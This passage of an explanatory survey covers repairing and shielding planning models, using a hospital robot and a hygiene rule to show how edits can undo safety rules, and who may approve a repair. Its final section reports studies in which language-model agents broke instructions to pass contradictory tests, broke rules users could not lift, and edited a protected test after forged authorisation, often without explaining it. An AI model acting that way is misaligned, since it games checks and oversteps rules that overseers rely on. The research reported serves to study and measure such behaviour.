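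They prove that these edits can only remove plans. An extra precondition never makes an action applicable where it wasn't before. The other two edits can only leave fewer facts true afterwards, and in their formalism, preconditions and goals only require facts to be true. Any plan that works after the edits therefore also worked before them. (If a precondition could require a fact to be false, making that fact false might enable a new plan.)

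Suppose a hospital model is missing its hygiene rule, so the enter action requires only at-hall, even though there is gel in the hall. We add a fact, dirty, which is true at the start and which the disinfect action makes false. The forbidden goal is at-ward and dirty, and the robot can reach it by entering without disinfecting first. All three kinds of edit can make this goal unreachable, as the following examples show.

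| Edit to enter | What it means in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Add the precondition clean | The robot must disinfect itself before it enters |
| Remove at-ward from its effects | The robot never arrives in the ward, even if it is clean |
| Make it delete dirty | Rolling through the door cleans the robot |

Only the first edit implements the hygiene rule. The second blocks every errand into the ward, and the third still lets unwashed robots enter but stops the model from listing them as dirty. All three are optimal by Pozanco and colleagues' definition, which requires the fewest edits but does not require any useful task to stay solvable.

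An example from Pozanco and colleagues has the same problem. In an approval workflow, an application can end up both approved and escalated, which should never happen. One suggested fix allows direct approval only for safe clients. Another stops the escalation action from marking the application as escalated. This second fix removes the forbidden combination from the model, but a client who raises concerns can still get direct approval. Pozanco and colleagues note that the best fix depends on what the actions mean.

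### Methods and results

Pozanco and colleagues compare three approaches. The first lists the plans that reach the forbidden state without visiting any state twice, then uses an optimisation program to find the fewest edits that block them all. Variants list only 10 or 100 plans.

The second approach searches through sets of edits. It runs a planner on the edited task, and if the planner finds a plan, the search considers only further edits that would block that plan. Breadth-first search tries all sets of one edit, then all sets of two, and so on. Depth-first search keeps adding edits up to a limit, and Monte Carlo tree search uses plan length and planning time to guide the search.

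The third approach, AGA, picks the goal fact, among those not true at the start, that the fewest actions make true, and removes it from the effects of all those actions. It does this without search.

They tested the methods on 90 tasks, 40 artificial and 50 from standard planning domains, with half an hour per task. The table gives totals over all task groups.

| Method | Tasks made unsolvable, of 90 | Are the edits always the fewest possible? |
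|---|---|---|
| AGA | 90 | No |
| Block 100 plans | 49 | Only if the list is complete |
| Depth-first search, up to 15 edits | 43 | No |
| Breadth-first search | 42 | Yes |
| Block all plans, up to 10,000 | 40 | Only if the list is complete |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33 | No |
| Block 10 plans | 24 | Only if the list is complete |

AGA was also usually the fastest method, but on the artificial tasks it made on average 47.8 percent more edits than necessary. Its success rate is weak evidence that the edits are sensible, because removing an effect everywhere is bound to work. In the hospital example, dirty is true from the start, so AGA picks at-ward and removes it from enter, which would close the ward to clean robots as well.

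Blocking only ten plans often left the forbidden state reachable through other plans. In the 30 artificial tasks with 16 or more plans, this method always returned edits, but they never made the task unsolvable.

Pozanco and colleagues inspected some of the edits and found preconditions that made no sense. In Blocksworld, one method disabled an action by requiring on(d,d), which means block d is on top of itself. In a satellite domain, tree search made the action that calibrates an instrument require the instrument to be calibrated already. No other action could calibrate it, so this one became unusable. Pozanco and colleagues recommend restricting the allowed edits to prevent preconditions like on(d,d).

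Such preconditions are also a problem for whoever maintains the model later. A modeller who finds on(d,d) in an action would reasonably delete it, and a language model asked for plausible corrections would probably suggest the same. If that precondition was blocking the forbidden state, deleting it makes the state reachable again.

### How a repair undoes a shield

Lin and colleagues' method for positive plans uses the reverse of the three shielding edits, so each shielding edit has exactly one repair edit that undoes it. By the same argument as before, these repair edits can only add plans.

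A shield with the fewest possible edits is especially fragile, because undoing any one of them makes the forbidden state reachable again. If it didn't, the remaining edits would be a smaller shield. For the artificial tasks with 64 plans, the smallest shields had 40 edits, and undoing any one of the 40 breaks the shield.

A repair program may reverse such an edit to make a task solvable. After AGA has removed at-ward from the effects of enter, even a clean robot has no plan for an errand into the ward. When the modeller asks for a repair, the program puts the effect back. Gragera and colleagues created their test cases by deleting effects from actions. AGA builds a shield the same way, so a method that is good at restoring forgotten effects will also be good at undoing this kind of shield.

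A single search has to ensure both that the robot can reach the ward and that it cannot get there dirty. Running the two programs in turn could go on forever when there is no gel, because the shielding program could keep adding clean to the preconditions of enter and the repair program could keep removing it to make the errand possible.

If an organisation already has a shielded model, it can keep the forbidden goals as tests. After every repair, it runs a planner on each of these goals, and the repair fails if the planner finds a plan for any of them. Pozanco and colleagues use the same check to confirm that their edits work. The check must consider all possible plans, since blocking a sample of ten plans was often not enough.

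### Testing the nine changes against two rules

Suppose the hospital has written down two rules outside the model. The state rule requires the robot to be clean whenever it is in the ward. Under the order rule, the robot must not perform enter until it has performed disinfect. For each change, the table shows the result of checking these rules against every sequence of actions the robot can then execute, including sequences that don't reach the goal.

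| Change | State rule | Order rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gel at the start | obeyed | obeyed |
| 2. Clean at the start | obeyed | broken by *enter* |
| 3. In the ward at the start | broken at the start | obeyed |
| 4. disinfect needs no gel | obeyed | obeyed |
| 5. enter needs no clean | broken by *enter* | broken by *enter* |
| 6. call adds gel | obeyed | obeyed |
| 7. call adds clean | obeyed | broken by *call, enter* |
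| 8. call adds at-ward | broken by *call* | obeyed |
| 9. No goal | obeyed | obeyed |

For change 5, the check takes one step. The robot starts in the state {at-hall}, and enter now needs only at-hall. Applying enter leads to {at-ward}, which breaks both rules because clean is false and the robot has not disinfected itself.

After change 7, the sequence *call, enter* leads to {at-ward, called, clean}. The robot is clean in the ward, as the state rule requires, but it entered without performing *disinfect*, which the order rule forbids.

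Change 8 has the opposite result. A call leads to {at-hall, called, at-ward}, which breaks the state rule because an unwashed robot is in the ward. The robot did not use enter, which still requires it to be clean, so the order rule is not violated.

To accept a change, we have to check all the states that the robot can reach. After change 6 there are four:

1. {at-hall}, where only call is possible
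2. {at-hall, called, gel}, where the robot can disinfect itself
3. {at-hall, called, gel, clean}, where it can enter
4. {at-ward, called, gel, clean}, where no action is possible

The robot is in the ward only in the fourth state, and it is clean there. It can get from the second state to the third only by disinfecting itself, so both rules hold.

Using both rules leaves changes 1, 4, 6 and 9. Change 9 passes because the robot doesn't need to go anywhere. Change 4 passes because neither rule mentions gel. If disinfection really needs gel, the robot will perform disinfect without any and carry germs into the ward, and the rules won't detect this because they check only the model, which lists the robot as clean.

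The order rule also rejects change 7 when a nurse actually wipes the robot down. The rejection is correct if the hospital insists on its own disinfection procedure, but not if it only wants the robot to be clean.

### Requiring a plan and safe runs

The unrepaired hospital model satisfies both rules too, so a repaired model must also have at least one plan. The universal scenarios of Gigante and colleagues include this requirement, but they apply only to sequences that reach the goal.

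Checking only the plans for the repaired task can miss a removed safety rule. Suppose there is gel in the hall, the goal is at-ward and clean, and somebody makes change 5. Every plan still disinfects the robot before it enters, because otherwise it would not be clean at the end, so a check of the plans would find nothing wrong. But the robot can now perform enter without being disinfected first, and a planner will skip disinfection on the next errand whose goal is only at-ward.

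Sheng and Bercher provide a way to check all executable sequences, which is to give a universal constraint an empty goal. A safe repair of the hospital's actions then needs two constraints:

- an existential constraint with the real goal, which any plan satisfies
- a universal constraint with an empty goal and the pattern (¬enter U disinfect) ∨ G ¬enter

The second half of the pattern allows sequences in which the robot never enters. Without it, the constraint would reject a sequence in which the robot only calls a nurse, because "until" requires disinfect to happen eventually.

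### Starting states that the test leaves out

Checking every action sequence from one initial state can miss a removed safety rule, because an edit to an action also affects tasks that start from other states. Suppose a repair allows unwashed robots to enter an operating theatre. If the theatre is locked in the initial state and no action can unlock it, no sequence from that state breaks the rule, but an unwashed robot could enter in a later task that starts with the door open.

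For a rule about states, regression can cover other starting states without searching for plans. For each action, we assume that the rule and the action's preconditions hold, then check that the rule must still hold afterwards. If every action passes, no sequence of actions can break the rule from any starting state that obeys it.

In the unrepaired hospital model, enter passes the check because it requires clean to be true and leaves it true. Disinfect and call pass because neither puts the robot in the ward or makes it dirty. Enter fails after change 5, and call fails after change 8. Changes 4, 6 and 7 pass, in agreement with the table.

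This check can reject safe models, because it includes states the robot can never reach. Suppose disinfect also issues a pass, and enter requires the pass instead of clean. If the robot starts without a pass, it can enter only when clean. But the check includes a dirty robot with a pass, so it rejects enter. The modeller can fix this by adding a second rule that any robot with a pass is clean, and checking both rules together. Searching all reachable states avoids such false alarms, but it can take far longer and covers only the starting states somebody tries.

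### An excuse that makes the robot clean

The ban on changing goal facts in an excuse does not cover facts that a safety rule depends on. In the original hospital task, the causal ranking happens to help, because it prefers {gel} to {clean}.

Suppose the modeller has forgotten the action disinfect. No remaining action can make the robot clean, so gel is useless and clean is a static fact. The only acceptable excuse is now {clean}. It is good because no other excuse explains it, and it is perfect whatever its cost.

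This excuse is sensible as an explanation, because a nurse who is told that the robot could enter the ward if it were clean knows what to do. Using it to edit the initial state is dangerous, because the planner then returns the plan *enter* for a robot that nobody has washed. The state rule would not detect this, because the model lists the robot as clean, but the order rule would, because *enter* would come without *disinfect*.

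A simple remedy is to extend the ban on changing goal facts to every fact that a safety rule mentions. Gigante and colleagues' plausibility constraints can express this by requiring that the fact clean keep its recorded value in the initial state. The task with the forgotten action then has no excuse, so the modeller has to look for the error in the actions.

### Freezing what the rule depends on

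To protect the state rule from edits to the actions, we can likewise freeze the actions that produce the facts it mentions. These are disinfect, which produces clean, and enter, which produces at-ward. Freezing them prevents changes 4 and 5.

Freezing these two actions isn't enough, because changes 7 and 8 let the call action produce the same facts. The freeze must also stop other actions from gaining or losing effects on clean and at-ward. Protecting the two facts in the initial state rules out changes 2 and 3, and protecting the goal rules out change 9. Only changes 1 and 6 are left, and both supply gel.

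If these repairs are wrong, the robot may again end up dirty in the ward. For example, the dispenser may be empty although the model lists gel in the hall. If the robot performs the disinfecting action without gel and the planner never checks the result, the record will list the robot as clean. We could freeze gel too, but then none of the nine changes would be allowed. In a larger model, we could go on to freeze whatever supplies the gel, and so on, until repairs could change nothing that matters for the task. At some point in this chain, a person or a reliable sensor has to confirm a fact in the hospital itself.

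Freezing whole actions also protects rules whose reasons nobody recorded. For example, if enter also requires the corridor door to be closed, the freeze preserves that precondition too. It doesn't protect the preconditions of actions that no written rule applies to.

A freeze can also block a correct repair. If the hospital has installed an ultraviolet lamp, the disinfect action no longer needs gel, and change 4 is correct. Someone with the authority then has to lift the freeze on that action.

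## Who may approve a repair

Change 4 drops gel from the preconditions of disinfect. Who has to agree to this edit depends on the robot's equipment and the hospital's hygiene rules. If the robot already has an ultraviolet lamp, a modeller can make the edit after checking that the lamp works. If the hospital has not bought one, somebody has to buy and fit it first. If the lamp works but the hygiene rules accept only gel, the infection-control team has to change the rules.

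### Corrections, requests and relaxations

Anyone who proposes a repair is making at least one of three claims:

- A correction claims that the model describes the world wrongly. It needs evidence, which anybody can supply.
- A request claims that somebody should change the world. It needs a person who is able and willing to do so.
- A relaxation claims that a rule should give way. It needs the agreement of whoever set the rule, or of somebody they have authorised.

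Planning researchers have no standard version of this division. It follows from the three reasons a task can lack a plan: the model is wrong, the world lacks something the plan needs, or a rule forbids the plan. The same edit can address any of the three, depending on the facts about the hospital, so the edit alone does not show which reason is being claimed.

| Change | As a correction | As a request | As a relaxation |
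|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gel in the hall at the start | The dispenser is full, and a sensor missed it | Someone should fill the dispenser | The gel in the hall is reserved for visitors, and the robot should be allowed to use it |
| 4. disinfect needs no gel | The robot already has a lamp | Someone should fit a lamp | The lamp works, but the rules accept only gel and should accept the lamp too |
| 5. enter needs no clean | This ward has no such rule, and the modeller copied it from the operating theatre | The rule covers only wards with vulnerable patients, and someone should move those patients | The ward should admit the robot unwashed |
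| 6. call adds gel | Nurses already bring gel when called | Nurses should start bringing gel | Nurses may not take gel out of the ward, and they should be allowed to |

Some repairs involve two claims. If the nurses are willing to bring gel but are not allowed to take it out of the ward, change 6 needs both their agreement and a change to the rule.

To support change 5 as a correction, the modeller would have to find the hygiene policy and show that it does not cover this ward. A video of an unwashed robot rolling into the ward shows that the robot is able to enter, but not that it is allowed to. A nurse's offer to hold the door open does not establish permission either, because the nurse did not set the rule.

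The claim also determines when a modeller should edit the model. The modeller can make a correction as soon as there is evidence for it, but must wait to make a requested edit until somebody has made that change in the world.

A repair should relax a rule only as far as the approval allows. Suppose the infection-control team lets the robot in unwashed for one errand. Change 5 would let it in unwashed on every later errand too, because it edits the domain model. A narrower repair keeps the action enter unchanged and adds a second action, enter-with-waiver, which needs at-hall and waiver and has the same effects as enter. The modeller then includes the fact waiver only in the initial state of the approved errand. The modeller also has to stop repair programs from adding this fact, because no action produces it, which makes it a good candidate for a program that looks for excuses.

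### Edits that somebody can carry out

Environment design requires every edit to the model to match a change that somebody can make, which gives it a built-in check on requests. Bercher and colleagues, who cite a 2009 paper by Zhang, Chen and Parkes for this approach, explain that many of the methods search only within a given set of possible changes. For the hospital, the set might include filling the dispenser, fitting a lamp and asking the nurses to bring gel, but not editing the model so that a phone call puts the robot in the ward.

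In goal recognition design, which Keren and colleagues have studied, the designer changes the environment to reveal early which goal an agent is pursuing, rather than to make a task solvable. Plans for different goals often begin with the same steps, and an observer cannot distinguish them until they diverge. The designer therefore looks for changes that shorten this shared beginning.

Whoever lists the allowed changes has to leave out those that people can make but have no right to make. For example, a warehouse supervisor who can move shelves can also move one in front of a fire exit. In the hospital, an administrator could probably delete the hygiene rule from the robot's software in a minute, so a test of feasibility alone would not rule out change 5.

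### Corrections that users can dispute

Model reconciliation explains a robot's plan by correcting a person's model of the robot. Bercher and colleagues note that every edit normally has to agree with the planner's own model, which usually counts as the truth. If a visitor believes that the ward admits unwashed robots, an explanation can include the hygiene rule, but not an invented rule that makes the robot's plan look sensible. Researchers have also studied explanations without this restriction, which they call "lies".

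The restriction depends on the accuracy of the planner's model. If the model wrongly records the dispenser as empty, the planner's explanations will repeat the mistake. RADAR, a decision-support system by Grover and colleagues (2020), allows for such mistakes. According to Bercher and colleagues, its users can override some of the parts of the model that an explanation highlights, because they may have information that the system lacks. RADAR's designers don't assume that the user is always right, so where the planner may have better information, the explanation becomes part of a dialogue in which the user and the planner establish which version is correct.

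This works well for disagreements about facts. A nurse standing next to a full dispenser should be able to override a record that it is empty. But a nurse who thinks the hygiene rule is pointless should not be able to override it, even if they know the ward well. Such a system would therefore have to record who may override each part of the model.

### Asking for permission before acting

A robot can also ask about its restrictions one at a time. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has to turn off a switch. It could reach the switch by crossing a carpet, which would get dirty, or by going through a room where it would have to move a box and open a door. Nobody has told the robot whether it may do any of this, so it knows of no safe route.

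They model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which actions may have random outcomes. A solution is a policy, which chooses an action for every state the robot may encounter. (If outcomes are certain, following a policy amounts to carrying out a plan.) Each state is described by features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The robot sorts these into three groups: free features, which it may change, locked features, which it must not change, and unknown features. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise, and proceeds as follows:

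1. Look for a policy that reaches the goal and changes only free features. If there is one, follow the best such policy.
2. Otherwise, check whether a policy would exist if all the unknown features were free. If not, report that no safe policy exists.
3. Otherwise, ask the user about one unknown feature, move it to the free or locked group, and start again.

The search resembles the method of Welt and colleagues, who remove as few variables as possible to make a task solvable. But Zhang and colleagues point out that their robot can only choose which constraint to ask about, and cannot remove one by itself.

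The robot should ask as few questions as possible, so it needs an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free. In one example, two routes lead to the switch. Both change feature A, the upper route also changes B, and the lower route also changes C. A is free with probability 0.5, and B and C are each free with probability 0.6.

It seems natural to pick the route most likely to be allowed and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free, which is B or C. But asking about A first is better:

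- If the robot starts with A, there is a 50 percent chance that A is locked and one question is enough. Otherwise it asks about B, and about C only if B is locked. The expected number of questions is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7.
- If the robot starts with B and B is free, it still has to ask about A. If B is locked, it asks about C, and then about A if C is free. The expected number is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 2.24.

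Trying every possible order of questions takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues give each feature a score. They use two collections of sets. One contains the features that each route changes, here {A, B} and {A, C}. If every route contains a locked feature, there is no safe policy. The other contains the smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were locked, here {A} and {B, C}. Once each of these contains a free feature, a safe policy exists. The score is

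P(free) × (share of blocking sets with the feature) + P(locked) × (share of routes with the feature)

This gives 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 for A and 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5 for B and C, so the robot asks about A.

A slower scoring rule estimates how many questions would remain after each possible answer, and it leads to fewer questions when permission is unlikely. If A is free with probability 0.9 but B and C only with probability 0.1 each, the simple score still puts A first, which takes 2.71 questions on average. The slower rule puts B first, because B and C are probably both locked and two questions can confirm this. This order takes 2.09 on average.

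Zhang and colleagues tested both rules on random layouts of a small grid with up to 14 carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. Both rules needed only slightly more questions than the best possible strategy, and much less computation. With 14 carpets, the best strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question. Computing it was impractical for a larger grid with 40 carpets, so the researchers compared the rules with an oracle given all the answers in advance. The slower rule again came closer.

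Two years earlier, Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, had assumed that the robot already knows a safe policy and is looking for a better one. The robot may ask the user only one question, about a limited number of features. It ignores features that no best policy would change, whatever the user's answers, such as a box that is not in the way. Among questions about the remaining features, it picks the one that, at worst, falls least short of the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues note that a shortcut in choosing the question may waste the user's time but cannot make the robot unsafe, because the robot still changes only features that it knows are free to change.

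Both papers assume a single user whose answers are final. In the hospital, a porter who sends the robot on an errand has the authority to let it move the porter's trolley, but not to let it enter the ward unwashed, so the robot would need to know whom to ask about each feature. Zhang and colleagues mention robots that answer to several users as future work.

### When every plan breaks a safety rule

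If the infection-control team refuses permission and nobody can find any gel, every way into the ward breaks the hygiene rule. Weld and Etzioni argue in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) that an agent in this position should refuse the task. Their example is a software agent that has to reduce disk use to below 90 percent. If it can do so only by deleting valuable files, it should leave the disk as it is.

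"The First Law of Robotics" distinguishes two kinds of rule. Under a dont-disturb rule, whatever satisfies a given condition at the start must still satisfy it after every step of the plan. A restore rule only requires the agent to restore the condition by the end, for example by compressing files again after reading them. Dont-disturb rules take priority over the user's goal, but the goal takes priority over restore rules. If the agent can carry out a command only by leaving a file uncompressed, it should carry out the command.

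The planner checks each action against the dont-disturb rules before adding it to the plan. Suppose a rule forbids deleting files that have no backup on tape. The planner can make such a deletion safe by adding an earlier step that copies the file to tape. If it cannot make the deletion safe, it must leave it out and look for another way to free up space. The planner treats restore rules more leniently. It first finds a safe plan, then tries to add clean-up steps. If a clean-up step is impossible, the planner drops that step and keeps the plan.

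An agent that does nothing breaks no dont-disturb rule, so it can always refuse. Weld and Etzioni concede that refusing is not always enough, because Asimov's First Law, the fictional law in their title, also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. They also leave open whether an agent can handle trade-offs without using a lot of computation to work out how good each outcome would be.

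The case for strict refusal is that a safety rule matters most when it blocks a task. The hygiene rule only adds one step to the robot's plan when there is gel in the hall, but it keeps the robot out when there is none, which is when a repair program starts searching for preconditions to drop. If a blocked errand counts as a reason to relax the rule, the rule protects patients only when it is easy to follow. Asking for permission each time does not remove the risk. If a busy supervisor mistakenly approves 5 percent of unsafe exceptions, the chance of at least one such mistake in 50 independent requests for unsafe exceptions is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

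Refusal can also do harm. If the robot is carrying medicine that a patient needs within the hour, stopping at the door may be worse than bringing in germs. An unexplained refusal would also leave the dispenser empty or a mistaken rule in place. The robot should therefore stay out but report which rule stopped it and what would allow it to enter. An excuse such as "if there were gel in the hall" can supply the second part.

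The argument for negotiable rules is that rule-writers cannot foresee every case and often expect to make exceptions. An infection-control team, for example, might well let in an unwashed robot that is bringing a defibrillator. A robot that cannot account for such exceptions would follow the rule against the rule-writers' wishes.

This is a good reason to let people negotiate, but no one negotiates when a planner weighs the rule against a penalty that somebody may have set too low. The team can instead write the exception into the rule, so that the enter action requires either a clean robot or a cardiac alarm in the ward, or it can grant a waiver when the case arises. The planner then still follows the rule strictly, and the people responsible for the rule can still change it. The modeller has to protect the alarm fact too, because a repair that added it to the initial state would let the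 robot in even when there was no alarm.

### Language models with impossible tasks

Agents based on language models face a similar choice when they cannot complete a task within the rules, although they have no formal planning model to repair. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification. An agent could pass the tests only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 did so on 76 percent of the tasks in one set and 54 percent in another. When it could hand a task to a person instead, the second figure fell to 9 percent, although this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found large differences between newer models on 20 small tasks of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet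 5.5 never broke the instructions in 240 runs and reported the conflict in 238 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke them in 103 of 120 runs. Three models broke the instructions in the main experiment, and they clearly explained the conflict in only 27 percent of the runs where they broke them. In an exploratory follow-up, Ozer and Nti also told seven models that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, and none broke the instructions in 280 runs.

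Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested whether agents break rules that the user has no authority to lift, such as a requirement for a second signature on a payment. Twelve open models broke such a rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user stated it, but in 32.2 percent when it appeared only in an internal document. These figures rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent when the agents were also told to keep going until the task was done and reminded if they stopped early. Under these conditions, 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules came after the agent had opened the relevant section, so the agents had rarely overlooked the rule. False permission may also lead agents to break rules. In one set-up of a very small experiment by Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a protected test in two of seven runs after receiving a forged authorisation, and in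 none without it.
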